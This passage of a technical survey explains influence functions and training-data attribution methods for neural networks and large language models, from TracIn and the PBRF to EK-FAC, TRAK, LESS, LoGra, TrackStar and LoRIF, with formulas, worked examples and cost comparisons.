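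Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, use this formula to estimate the effect of removing an example from one training step. They note that an early text about quantum computing, for instance, matters less to the final model if many similar texts follow, because those texts teach the model much the same thing. When they applied their method to Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, the estimated influence was high very briefly at the start of training, then stayed low for a long time before rising again towards the end.

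The formula is also limited by its assumption that the two runs stay close together. Schioppa and colleagues found that the distance between the runs' parameters could grow faster than linearly with the number of steps, and that influence predictions became less accurate as training went on. They concluded that influence estimates can predict the effect of a limited number of fine-tuning steps, but not of retraining in general. A few steps on influential examples were still enough to correct wrong predictions in language and image models.

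So TracIn explains reasonably well how the query's loss fell during a run, as Garima and colleagues intended, but it does not predict well how the finished model would differ without the example. The use of checkpoints adds a further error, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still lists as a weakness of the method.

### Influence functions compared with retraining

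Koh and Liang had compared influence functions with retraining for only one full neural network, which was very small. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) extended the comparison to networks of different depths and widths, with and without regularization. They removed one training example at a time, continued training from the finished parameters, and measured the change in a query's loss. They calculated how well the influence scores correlated with these changes.

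They began with Iris, a small data set of flower measurements, for which they could compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, and 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. The curvature of the loss increased with depth, which may explain why a straight-line approximation failed. Replacing the exact inverse Hessian with the stochastic estimate made little difference, so the estimate was not the main problem.

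The tests on larger networks used handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay, roughly in order of depth. Each correlation comes from one query and the 40 training examples with the highest influence scores for it.

| Network | MNIST, query with highest loss | MNIST, query with median loss | CIFAR-10, query with highest loss | CIFAR-10, query with median loss |
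|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The estimates were good for the small network that Koh and Liang had used and mostly got worse in deeper networks. Even in the small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the query, and was much lower for training examples with low influence scores. Weight decay did not always help. For the query with the highest loss on CIFAR-10, VGG13 had a correlation of 0.73 without weight decay and 0.63 with it.

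The largest test used ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, and a network of 25.5 million parameters. For two queries, the correlations between influence scores and retraining results were below 0.15. But the retraining results were unreliable at this scale. When Basu and colleagues trained for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing anything, the loss on one of the queries fell by 0.679. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of one image in 1.2 million. The low correlations therefore don't show whether the influence scores or the retraining measurements were inaccurate.

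Basu and colleagues concluded that influence functions in deep learning are fragile in general. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) still described the cause as unclear, and they examined the metrics and procedures that researchers use to check influence scores.

### Five sources of mismatch

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, looked for the cause by going from full retraining without an example to the influence estimate in five stages, changing one thing at a time. At each stage they measured how far the network's outputs moved.

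The first difference is the starting point. Full retraining starts from the initial parameters, but an influence function describes a small change around the trained parameters. Because a neural network has many minima, retraining from the trained parameters can end at different parameters than full retraining does. Bae and colleagues call this difference the warm-start gap.

The second difference, the proximity gap, arises because damping penalizes movement in the parameters. The third, the non-convergence gap, arises because most training runs stop before reaching a minimum. If training then continues without $z$, much of the resulting change comes from the extra training rather than from removing $z$.

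The last two are approximation errors. The linearization error comes from treating the response to removal as linear, and the solver error comes from inverting the curvature matrix only approximately.

They measured all five for logistic regression, several image networks and one small language model, a two-layer transformer trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. These are the sizes for the transformer, averaged over 20 removals:

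| Source | Distance between outputs |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | 61.7 |
| Linearization error | 5.0 |
| Solver error | 3.3 |

In logistic regression all five were practically zero, as the theory predicts, but in the neural networks the first three were generally much larger than the last two. Bae and colleagues call the first three "gaps" rather than "errors" because they are differences between answers to different questions. The last two, the linearization and solver errors, are mistakes in calculating an answer.

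Bae and colleagues' results agree only partly with those of Basu and colleagues. Both groups found that weight decay brings influence scores closer to retraining. Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between depth and the size of the five components, and their linearization error shrank in wider networks. The groups also disagree about whether it matters where retraining starts. Basu and colleagues reported that retraining from scratch and retraining from the finished parameters gave similar results, so they used the latter, which needs less computation.

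### The proximal Bregman response function

If the first three gaps reflect a different question, it should be possible to write that question down. Bae and colleagues call the answer to it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\theta^s$ be the current parameters, whether or not training has converged, and let $f_i(\theta)$ be the network's outputs on training example $i$. For the removal of $z$ from $n$ examples, the PBRF gives the parameters that minimize

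$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f_i(\theta),\, f_i(\theta^s)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n} L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\, \|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$$

The second term has a minus sign, so it favors a higher loss on $z$. The first term limits this effect by penalizing changes to the model's current predictions on the training data, and the third by penalizing changes to its parameters. The PBRF therefore describes how the current model would change if we raised its loss on one example while keeping its predictions and parameters close to their current values.

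The distance $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a convex function and its tangent. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ as a function of the outputs $y$, and $y^s$ are the current outputs, then

$$D_i(y, y^s) = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y^s) - \nabla \ell_i(y^s)^\top (y - y^s)$$

It is zero at the current outputs and never negative. For the usual loss of a language model, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, from the model's current next-token probabilities to its new ones. The correct token does not appear in the formula, so the model has to stay close to what it already predicts, even where its predictions are wrong.

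Because both penalties are at their minimum at $\theta^s$, the derivation of the influence function works without assuming that training has converged. The curvature of the penalties at that point is $G + \lambda I$, with

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i^\top H_i J_i$$

where $J_i$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters and $H_i$ the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix. Unlike the Hessian of a neural network, it has no negative eigenvalues, provided the loss is convex in the outputs, as the usual loss is. To first order, removing $z$ moves the parameters by

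$$\frac{1}{n}\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1} g_z$$

This is the damped influence function with $G$ in place of the Hessian, a substitution that was already common. *Steering by Influence* (2026) still uses the PBRF to justify this formula.

The PBRF and retraining can give opposite answers. Suppose that training on 1, 2, 3 and 10 stops early at $\theta = 1$, before reaching the mean of 4, and that $\lambda = 0.5$. Continuing without the 10 raises the estimate to 2. The PBRF lowers it to −0.8, away from the 10, and the influence formula lowers it to −0.5. For a query with the value 2, the loss starts at 0.5. It falls to zero when training continues without the 10, but rises to 3.92 under the PBRF. Some of the disagreement comes from the unfinished training. Continuing with the 10 would have raised the estimate to 4, so compared with that run, removing the 10 lowers the estimate by 2.

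On five neural networks trained on handwritten digits, influence scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.99 with the changes in loss that the PBRF gives. Their correlations with the changes from actual retraining ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 when it started from scratch, and from −0.28 to 0.51 when it started from the finished parameters. The rankings agreed less consistently, and for LeNet the rank correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52. Bae and colleagues report such correlations only for image and regression models, so the evidence for language models is that the linearization and solver errors were relatively small for the small transformer.

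### A different claim

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not necessarily fragile, but accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining without an example. This is a fair description of their results, but the method was attractive because Koh and Liang presented influence as an estimate of that effect. A high correlation with the PBRF doesn't establish whether a model would still give a certain answer if a document had never been in its training data. The agreement is also partly built in, because the PBRF is designed so that its first-order approximation is the damped influence function. A high correlation shows that the approximation and the solver work well.

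The PBRF is still useful for testing algorithms, since researchers can compare a faster solver with it without retraining from scratch. They can't use it to choose the amount of damping, however, because the damping strength $\lambda$ is part of its definition. More damping makes the influence function approximate the PBRF better, but it also widens the proximity gap, which moves the PBRF further from the result of retraining.

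Some applications, such as finding wrong labels, do not depend on the exact effects of retraining. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of their training images of digits, then ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. With the PBRF, checking the first fifth of the ranking found more than 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions were similarly effective.

There is also some evidence that influence scores help predict the effects of retraining. Bae and colleagues continued training twice from the final parameters, once with all the data and once without the example. Taking the difference between the two runs removes the effect of training for longer. Across four data sets, the correlation with influence scores rose from a range of 0.05–0.44 to 0.52–0.92. Much of the mismatch in these small networks therefore came from stopping training before it had converged.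 However, both runs start from the trained model, so the comparison doesn't show what a model trained from scratch would do.

Later researchers have accepted that damped influence functions approximate the PBRF rather than the leave-one-out effect. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used the PBRF as the target for much larger models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) agree that the standard fixes shift the target away from retraining. They add that the leave-one-out effect is a doubtful standard, because it is very sensitive to randomness in training and can miss the effects of groups of examples. Other researchers have tried to get closer to retraining with methods such as SOURCE and MAGIC, which use unrolling, meaning that they differentiate through the steps of the training run.

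## Influence functions for large language models since 2023

The damped influence score $g_q^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1} g_z$ is hard to compute for a large language model for two reasons. The first is that it requires inverting $G + \lambda I$, where the curvature matrix $G$ has a row and a column for every parameter. Koh and Liang's stochastic estimate avoids forming the matrix, but it can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much compute as a gradient, and must be repeated for every query. The second is the number of training examples. Each needs its own gradient $g_z$, and computing one for every text in a pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining the model.

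*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (August 2023), by Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, applied influence functions to language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest models previously analysed this way were image models with 300 million parameters.

### Two small matrices for each layer

To invert the curvature matrix, Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Martens and Grosse had published in 2015 as a way to speed up training. It relies on the outer-product form of the gradient in a linear layer, which is $\delta x^\top$ for a single token with input $x$ and error $\delta$. Written out as one long vector, this is the Kronecker product $x \otimes \delta$, which contains every entry of $x$ multiplied by every entry of $\delta$.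 The layer's block of the curvature matrix is the average of this vector's outer product with itself:

$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[(x x^\top) \otimes (\delta \delta^\top)\big]$$

K-FAC replaces the average of the product with the product of the averages:

$$G_\ell \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[\delta \delta^\top]$$

This would be exact if a layer's inputs and errors were statistically independent. K-FAC also ignores any interaction between the weights of different layers.

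The saving is enormous. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its curvature block has about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries. At two bytes per number, that would take more than 560 terabytes. The two factors $A$ and $S$ have about 34 million entries between them, or 67 megabytes. They also make the inverse easy to apply. If $V$ is the query's gradient for the layer, written as a matrix, then

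$$(A \otimes S)^{-1}\, \text{vec}(V) = \text{vec}\big(S^{-1} V A^{-1}\big)$$

where vec stacks a matrix into a vector. Inverting two matrices of this size takes little time, and it only has to happen once per model.

The errors $\delta$ in these averages come from sampling tokens from the model's own predictions and backpropagating as if they were the correct next tokens. For a model with a softmax output, the average then equals the Gauss–Newton matrix, the matrix in the PBRF. Using the actual next tokens from the text gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, whose properties Grosse and colleagues describe as less favourable.

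### The eigenvalue correction

Inputs and errors are rarely independent, and K-FAC can be badly wrong when they aren't. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and two cases are equally common. The input is (2, 0) with an error of 1 or −1 in the first case, and (0, 1) with an error of 3 or −3 in the second. The gradients are (±2, 0) and (0, ±3), so the true curvatures for the two weights are half of 4 and half of 9, or 2 and 4.5. K-FAC averages the squared inputs and squared errors separately, which gives 2 and 0.5 for the inputs and 5 for the error, then multiplies them to estimate curvatures of 10 and 2.5. The first estimate is five times too large, and the two weights are in the wrong order because the error is large when the input is small.

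EK-FAC, which George and colleagues published in 2018, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one directly. It works in four steps:

1. Run the model over a sample of training text and average the inputs and errors to get $A$ and $S$.
2. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices, meaning the directions that each matrix stretches without turning, and put them in the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_S$. Every pair of an eigenvector from $A$ and one from $S$ gives an eigenvector of $A \otimes S$.
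3. Go over the text again and measure the average squared gradient along each of these paired directions. Store the results, one per weight, in a matrix $\Lambda$.
4. For each query, rotate the gradient into these directions, divide each entry by its curvature plus the damping, and rotate it back:

$$Q_S \left[ \frac{Q_S^\top V Q_A}{\Lambda + \lambda} \right] Q_A^\top$$

where the division is entry by entry. In the example with two weights, the third step gives 2 and 4.5, the correct values. The correction can't repair the directions themselves if K-FAC gets those wrong. It also takes more memory. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, $\Lambda$ adds 16.8 million numbers, which brings the total to about 50 million, or three times the number of weights.

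The third step also accounts for correlations between tokens, which matter because the gradient for a text sequence is a sum over its tokens. The curvature would be $T$ times that of one token if the contributions of $T$ tokens were independent, and $T^2$ times if they were identical. Grosse and colleagues expect the correlation to vary by direction, with grammatical roles nearly independent from one token to the next and topics correlated over long stretches. They therefore compute $A$ and $S$ as if the tokens were independent, but measure $\Lambda$ with the gradients of whole sequences so that it includes the correlations.

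It isn't clear how much the correction helps in practice. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear improvement from it with compressed gradients and much smaller models, and used plain K-FAC, which needs one fewer pass through the data.

To simplify the problem further, Grosse and colleagues computed influence only for the MLP layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a transformer's parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed. They set the damping in each layer to a tenth of the average value in $\Lambda$. For the largest models, they also split each layer's curvature into smaller blocks to save memory. On the model with 810 million parameters, the EK-FAC scores agreed with the PBRF about as well as the older stochastic estimate did, and better than plain dot products. EK-FAC was also much faster when there were several queries, since each new query needs only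 the fourth step.

### Which texts to score

Even with a fast inverse, Grosse and colleagues still had to compute the training gradients. Saving them all was impractical because full gradients for a model of this size take longer to load from disk than to recompute. The researchers tried two ways to reduce the work.

One way to reduce the number of gradient computations was to select candidates by their word overlap with the query. Training sequences were ranked with a variant of BM25, which gives more weight to rare words, and gradients were computed only for the top 10,000. This saves computation but biases the results, because it misses cases in which a model learned from a text that expresses the same idea in different words. Those cases are among the most interesting. If two queries get different lists of influential texts, the difference may also come from the word search rather than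 from the model.

The other way was to compute each training gradient once and compare it with many queries before discarding it. The query gradients have to fit in memory for this, so Grosse and colleagues compressed them. They multiplied each query gradient by the inverse curvature, then replaced each layer's gradient matrix with its best rank-32 approximation. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the approximation takes 262,144 numbers to store instead of 16.8 million. The scores hardly changed, and hundreds of queries fitted in memory at once.

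Even so, they could search only a fraction of the pretraining data. To decide how much to search, they fitted a power law to the highest scores for each query and used it to predict how many random sequences they would need to scan to match the ten best from the word search. For most queries, the prediction was about 5 million. They scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens each, or around 5 billion tokens. This is a reasonable way to choose a sample size, but it can't rule out that the rest of the corpus contained even more influential texts.

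Each score is a sum of contributions from the layers, because the curvature approximation treats layers separately. It also splits into contributions from the tokens of the training text, which helps to find the relevant sentence in a long document. However, the position with the highest score isn't always the one whose removal would matter most, because the gradient at each position depends on all the earlier tokens through the input and on all the later ones through the error.

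### Random projection and TRAK

Other researchers made the training gradients small enough to store. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed such a method in *TRAK*, five months before the EK-FAC paper. It uses random projection, which multiplies a gradient with $p$ entries by a random matrix to get a vector with only $k$ entries. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that this roughly preserves dot products. If the random entries have mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of two projected vectors, divided by $k$, equals the original dot product on average. For two unrelated vectors, the typical error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the product of their lengths, which is 1.1% for $k = 8{,}192$ and 3.1% for $k = 1{,}024$.

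TRAK starts by treating the trained network as linear in its parameters. Instead of the loss, it uses the output

$$f = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The loss is then $\log(1 + e^{-f})$, which is the loss of a logistic regression. With $f$ replaced by its straight-line approximation around the trained parameters, the network becomes a logistic regression in which the inputs are gradients. Statisticians have had a good approximation for deleting a data point from a logistic regression since 1981. It takes one Newton step from the fitted parameters, and it has a correction in the denominator much like the leverage term in Cook's formula. Park and colleagues found that this denominator made little difference and dropped it. Their score for training example $i$ is

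$$\tau_i = \phi_q^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi_i\, (1 - p_i)$$

where $\phi_q$ and $\phi_i$ are the projected gradients of $f$ for the query and the training example, and $\Phi$ has one row of this kind for each training example. Apart from its sign, $\phi_i(1-p_i)$ is the projected gradient of the loss, and $\Phi^\top\Phi$ plays the part of the curvature matrix. So TRAK arrives at nearly the same formula as the influence function, but in a space small enough to invert the matrix exactly.

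TRAK takes two more steps to reduce noise. Networks that differ only in their random seed can behave differently, and no training example can explain these differences, so TRAK averages over several models, each trained on a random part of the data. It then moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero, on the assumption that each prediction depends on only a few training examples.

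If the projection has too few dimensions, the ranking can mix up influential and irrelevant examples. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows, under assumptions about the data and the model, that projecting from $d$ to $k$ dimensions can shrink a training point's influence on itself by a factor of order $k/d$, while the bound on the scores of unrelated points falls only with $\sqrt{k/d}$. If $k$ is a hundredth of $d$, a point's influence on itself may shrink a hundredfold while the bound on unrelated scores shrinks only tenfold.

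For large language models, the size of the projection matrix is itself a problem. Park and colleagues worked with image classifiers and with language models of up to 300 million parameters. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) reports that projecting the gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model down to around 4,000 dimensions would take a random matrix of 128 terabytes.

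### LESS

Fine-tuning with LoRA produces smaller gradients because it trains only a small set of added matrices. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) used these gradients to choose fine-tuning examples that would help with a particular task. The method is closer to TracIn than to influence functions, because it adds up gradient similarities over several checkpoints and does not use an inverse curvature matrix.

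They begin with a short warm-up run. It trains a LoRA version of the model on a random 5% of the candidate examples for four epochs and saves a checkpoint after each. At each checkpoint, they compute the LoRA gradient of every candidate, which for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters has less than 2% as many entries as the model. They then work out the step that Adam would take on the example, using the running averages from the warm-up, and project this step to 8,192 numbers with a random matrix of ones and minus ones. The score is

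$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar\eta_i\, \cos\big(\nabla L(q, \theta_i),\ \Gamma(z, \theta_i)\big)$$

where $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in epoch $i$ and $\Gamma$ is the Adam step. Only the training example needs the Adam step, because the query does not move the parameters.

Computing the gradients for 270,000 candidates took 48 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, and storing them took 17.7 gigabytes. Choosing examples for a new task then takes less than a minute. The warm-up seems to be necessary. When Xia and colleagues used the original model's gradients, the average benchmark score was 46.2, compared with 46.0 for randomly selected data and 49.3 with the warm-up. But the version without the warm-up also lacked the Adam adjustment, because the running averages from pretraining were not available, and this may account for some of the difference.

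### Projecting inside each layer

LoRA gradients describe fine-tuning only. To make projection affordable for all the weights of a large model, Choe and colleagues used the same structure as K-FAC. Their method, LoGra, doesn't compute the gradient and then compress it. It uses one small random matrix $P_i$ for a layer's inputs and another, $P_o$, for its errors, and multiplies the compressed vectors:

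$$P_o \Big(\sum_t \delta_t x_t^\top\Big) P_i^\top = \sum_t (P_o\, \delta_t)(P_i\, x_t)^\top$$

The left side of the equation projects the full gradient matrix from both sides, and the right side gives the same result without forming that matrix. To compress the gradient of a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs to 64 by 64 numbers, an ordinary random projection needs a matrix with about 69 billion entries, while LoGra needs two matrices with about half a million entries in total. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the projection matrices shrink from 128 terabytes to about one gigabyte. Garima and colleagues had already described two-sided projection in their paper on TracIn.

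LoGra stores the compressed gradients on disk, so answering a query means searching the saved vectors. Choe and colleagues compared it with EK-FAC on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and a billion tokens of web text. EK-FAC had to recompute the training gradients for every four queries and scored 12 pairs of query and training text per second. At that rate, 256 queries would have taken 11,300 hours on an A100. LoGra scored 79,000 pairs per second, about 6,500 times as many. Much of this gain came from handling 256 queries at once. With four at a time, LoGra scored 1,600 pairs per second, still about 130 times as many as EK-FAC. LoGra needed 3.5 terabytes of disk space, against 89 gigabytes for EK-FAC, and the available disks could not hold gradients for more than the billion tokens.

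Choe and colleagues also explain why discarding most of a gradient might do little harm. Damping multiplies each eigenvector's contribution to the score by $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \lambda)$, where $\lambda_i$ is the curvature along that eigenvector, so it already removes most of what flat directions contribute. Projection removes directions entirely, which suggests keeping those with the highest curvature, which the K-FAC factors can identify. Doing so improved the results for small image classifiers but made them worse for GPT-2, so the argument from damping is only a partial explanation, and Choe and colleagues used random directions for large language models.

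### TrackStar

The largest search so far covered an entire pretraining corpus. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of 365 million English web passages with 160 billion tokens. They then compared every passage with each of 5,415 factual queries, without first narrowing down the candidates. Their method, TrackStar, turns each gradient into

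$$R^{-1/2}\, P\, \frac{\nabla L}{\sqrt{V}}$$

then scales the result to length 1 and takes the dot product between query and passage.

$V$ is the optimizer's running estimate of the average squared gradient for each parameter. Dividing the gradient by $\sqrt{V}$ keeps a few parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating, and this has to happen before the projection $P$ mixes the parameters. $P$ is two-sided, like LoGra's, and produces 65,536 numbers per passage. $R$ is a curvature matrix estimated from the projected gradients. Its exponent is −1/2 because it appears once in the query's vector and once in the passage's, so their dot product contains the full inverse.

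TrackStar estimates $R$ partly from the queries. Factual queries often share a template, such as "is located in the following country", and without a correction the search returned many passages that resembled the template rather than the fact. Chang and colleagues therefore mixed the curvature from the training gradients with curvature from the query gradients, giving the latter a weight of 90% or 99%. This downweights around 1,000 directions that most queries share. The results become more specific, but a passage's score then depends on which other queries are in the set, and no longer estimates only what would happen if that passage were missing from training.

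The stored vectors took up 87 terabytes. Results for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving as the number of dimensions grew, and Chang and colleagues stopped at 65,536 only because of memory limits.

### Why scores are normalised

Raw influence scores tend to rank the same few texts, which have very large gradients, at the top for many different queries. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0), text A's is (3, 40), and text B's is (1, 0.5). The dot products are 3 for A and 1 for B, so A ranks first, although nearly all of its gradient is perpendicular to the query's. Cosine similarity ranks B first, with 0.89 for B and 0.07 for A.

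The length of a text can also skew its influence score, in a direction that depends on how the loss is computed. Xia and colleagues averaged the loss over the tokens of an answer. Short answers had larger gradients and higher raw scores, because the gradients of many tokens partly cancel in an average. Chang and colleagues summed the loss over tokens, which gave long, irrelevant passages high raw scores. Grosse and colleagues found that a handful of tokens produced the high scores of many texts that seemed unrelated to a query. They marked such texts as spurious, although they could not tell whether the cause was an error in the method or a real effect.

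Choe and colleagues divide each score by a measure of how much the training text influences itself:

$$\frac{g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z}{\sqrt{g_z^\top H^{-1} g_z}}$$

This ranks texts by their effect on the query relative to their effect on the model as a whole. TrackStar produces the same ranking by scaling its vectors to length 1, because they have already been multiplied by the inverse square root of the curvature matrix.

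Normalisation made a large difference in the search of C4. Chang and colleagues scored how high the first passage stating the fact was ranked, with 1 meaning that such a passage always came first. The score was 0.003 with plain dot products, 0.252 with cosines, and 0.338 with cosines and the curvature correction. They also took one extra training step on each of the top ten passages and measured how much the probability of the correct answer increased. The average increase was 0.04 percentage points for passages ranked by dot product and 1.95 for those ranked by cosine. This is surprising, because the dot product is supposed to predict the effect of such a step. Chang and colleagues conclude that normalising removes noise from the scores.

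The disadvantage is that two texts with the same normalised score may have had very different effects on the query's loss.

### LoRIF

By 2026 disk space had become the main limit. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) timed LoGra on GPT-2 small and found that loading the stored gradients took 96% of the 211 seconds needed to answer a set of queries. Storing the gradients in fewer dimensions would have made the files smaller but the scores less accurate.

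LoRIF compresses the stored gradients a second time. After the two-sided projection, a text's gradient for one layer is a small matrix, and Li and colleagues found that a product of two vectors, $u v^\top$, often approximates it well enough. With a projection to 32 by 32, the full matrix has 1,024 entries. The two vectors have 32 each, so LoRIF stores 64 numbers per layer, a sixteenth as many. The dot product of two texts' gradients in that layer is then simply

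$$(u_A \cdot u_B)(v_A \cdot v_B)$$

which has the same form as the rule for a single token. For a given amount of storage, a larger projection of rank 1 worked better than a smaller one of higher rank. A 64 by 64 matrix of rank 1 takes 128 numbers, the same as a 32 by 32 matrix of rank 2, but usually gives better scores.

Larger projections again make the curvature matrix too large to be practical. For one layer of GPT-2 small, compressing the inputs and outputs only fourfold would require a matrix of more than 80 gigabytes. LoRIF keeps the curvature only in the $r$ directions in which the training gradients vary most. It divides a gradient's component along each of these directions by $\sigma_i^2 + \lambda$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the curvature in that direction, and divides the rest of the gradient by $\lambda$. With both changes, the time for the same queries fell from 211 seconds to 7.

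Li and colleagues applied LoRIF to Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters, using 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for the pretraining data of a model this large. Building the index still requires computing a gradient for every example, and Li and colleagues shortened long texts to make this feasible.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, screened fine-tuning data for examples that make a model less safe. They dropped the curvature correction and computed gradients for only the last four transformer blocks, which let them process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. They argue that screening requires only a ranking of the examples, not an estimate of the change in loss. But dropping the curvature correction can change the ranking as well as the scores. Grosse and colleagues found that influence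 is spread fairly evenly over a model's layers, with the more abstract patterns in the middle, so using only the last few blocks may miss some of those patterns, even if the method works well as a filter.

### From a fine-tuned model back to its pretraining data

Chat models go through both pretraining and fine-tuning, but most of these methods handle only one of the two. Grosse and colleagues took many of their queries from conversations with a fine-tuned assistant but computed influence using pretrained models. Their results therefore concern how a response became possible rather than why the assistant preferred it to another.

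Multi-stage influence functions connect the two stages. Let $\theta_p$ be the pretrained parameters, and suppose that fine-tuning minimizes its own loss $R_f$ plus a penalty for moving away from them:

$$R_f(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\, \|\theta - \theta_p\|^2$$

At the minimum $\theta_f$ the gradient is zero, so $\nabla R_f(\theta_f) + \alpha(\theta_f - \theta_p) = 0$. If the pretrained parameters shift by a small amount $\Delta\theta_p$, differentiating this condition shows that the fine-tuned ones shift by

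$$\Delta\theta_f = \alpha\,(H_f + \alpha I)^{-1}\, \Delta\theta_p$$

where $H_f$ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. The ordinary influence function gives the shift in $\theta_p$ from removing one of $n$ pretraining examples. Substituting it gives the change in the query's loss:

$$\frac{\alpha}{n}\; g_q^\top (H_f + \alpha I)^{-1} H_p^{-1}\, g_z$$

The query's gradient comes from the fine-tuned model, and the gradient $g_z$ and the Hessian $H_p$ come from the pretrained one. If $\alpha = 1$, a tenth of the parameter shift caused by a pretraining text remains after fine-tuning in directions where the fine-tuning loss has a curvature of 9, and all of it remains in directions where that loss is flat.

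The formula requires two inverse curvature matrices, and K-FAC or EK-FAC can approximate both. Its weak point is the penalty's weight, $\alpha$. Developers seldom add this penalty, and the parameters usually stay close to their starting point because fine-tuning is short. Anyone applying the formula therefore has to choose a value for $\alpha$, much as with damping. If $\alpha$ is zero, the formula gives no influence to pretraining, because fine-tuning would then reach the same minimum from any nearby starting point.

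### Software and learned scores

Most of these methods are now available in open-source libraries. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of the same name, which comes mainly from the research group EleutherAI and includes K-FAC, EK-FAC, LESS and TrackStar. The library was also the first open-source release of TrackStar and of the unrolling methods SOURCE and MAGIC. Users can either store an index of gradients or score the training texts as they are streamed. An index suits a project with many queries, because each gradient is computed only once. Streaming suits a small set of queries known in advance, needs little disk space, and allows uncompressed gradients.

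Bergson can also handle behaviours that have no single correct text. The user generates several responses to a prompt, has another language model grade how strongly each shows the behaviour, and uses the grades as rewards in a reinforcement learning loss, whose gradient serves as the query. Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to full unrolling that one has the resources to run. Unrolling requires checkpoints from the training run, but the developers of many open models publish only the final parameters. The dattri-LLM library covers several of the same methods and can also record gradients inside the user's existing training loop.

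AirRep does without gradients when it scores. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025), an encoder, which is a network that turns a text into a vector, learns to produce vectors whose dot products predict the effect of training data on a model. For a query $x$ and a group of training texts $S$, the score is

$$\text{Enc}(x)^\top\, \text{Agg}\big(\text{Enc}(z_i) : z_i \in S\big)$$

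where Agg combines the vectors of the group into one, using attention to decide how much weight each text gets. The score of a group can therefore differ from the sum of its members' scores. Gradient methods generally just add. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that LESS would give two copies of the same example twice the credit of one, although the second copy probably adds little. The price is that AirRep's scores depend on what the encoder has learned. A gradient comes directly from the model under study, whereas an encoder may be wrong about texts or models unlike those in its own training data.

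### What each method stores, assumes and costs

The table's times and sizes for EK-FAC, LoGra, TrackStar and LoRIF come from one comparison by Li and colleagues, who ran 487 queries on GPT-2 small against about 233,000 training examples. These figures exclude the one-time preparation. EK-FAC was by far the slowest of the four, but it predicted the results of retraining best.

| Method | What it stores | What it assumes | What it costs |
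|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Two matrices of eigenvectors per layer and one number per weight, but no training gradients | Layers do not interact, and K-FAC finds the right directions | 2.1 GiB and 20 hours, because it recomputes the training gradients |
| TRAK | One projected gradient per example from each of several models | The model is nearly linear around its trained parameters | Training several models, and a projection matrix that is too large for models with billions of parameters |
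| LESS | 8,192 numbers per example and checkpoint | A short LoRA run resembles the real fine-tuning, and the effects of separate steps add up | 17.7 GB and 48 GPU hours for 270,000 examples, plus the warm-up run |
| LoGra | A small gradient matrix per example and layer | The random projection keeps the directions that matter | 575 GiB and 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | A projected, corrected gradient per example, scaled to length 1 | As for LoGra, and directions common to all queries are unimportant | 575 GiB and 241 seconds |
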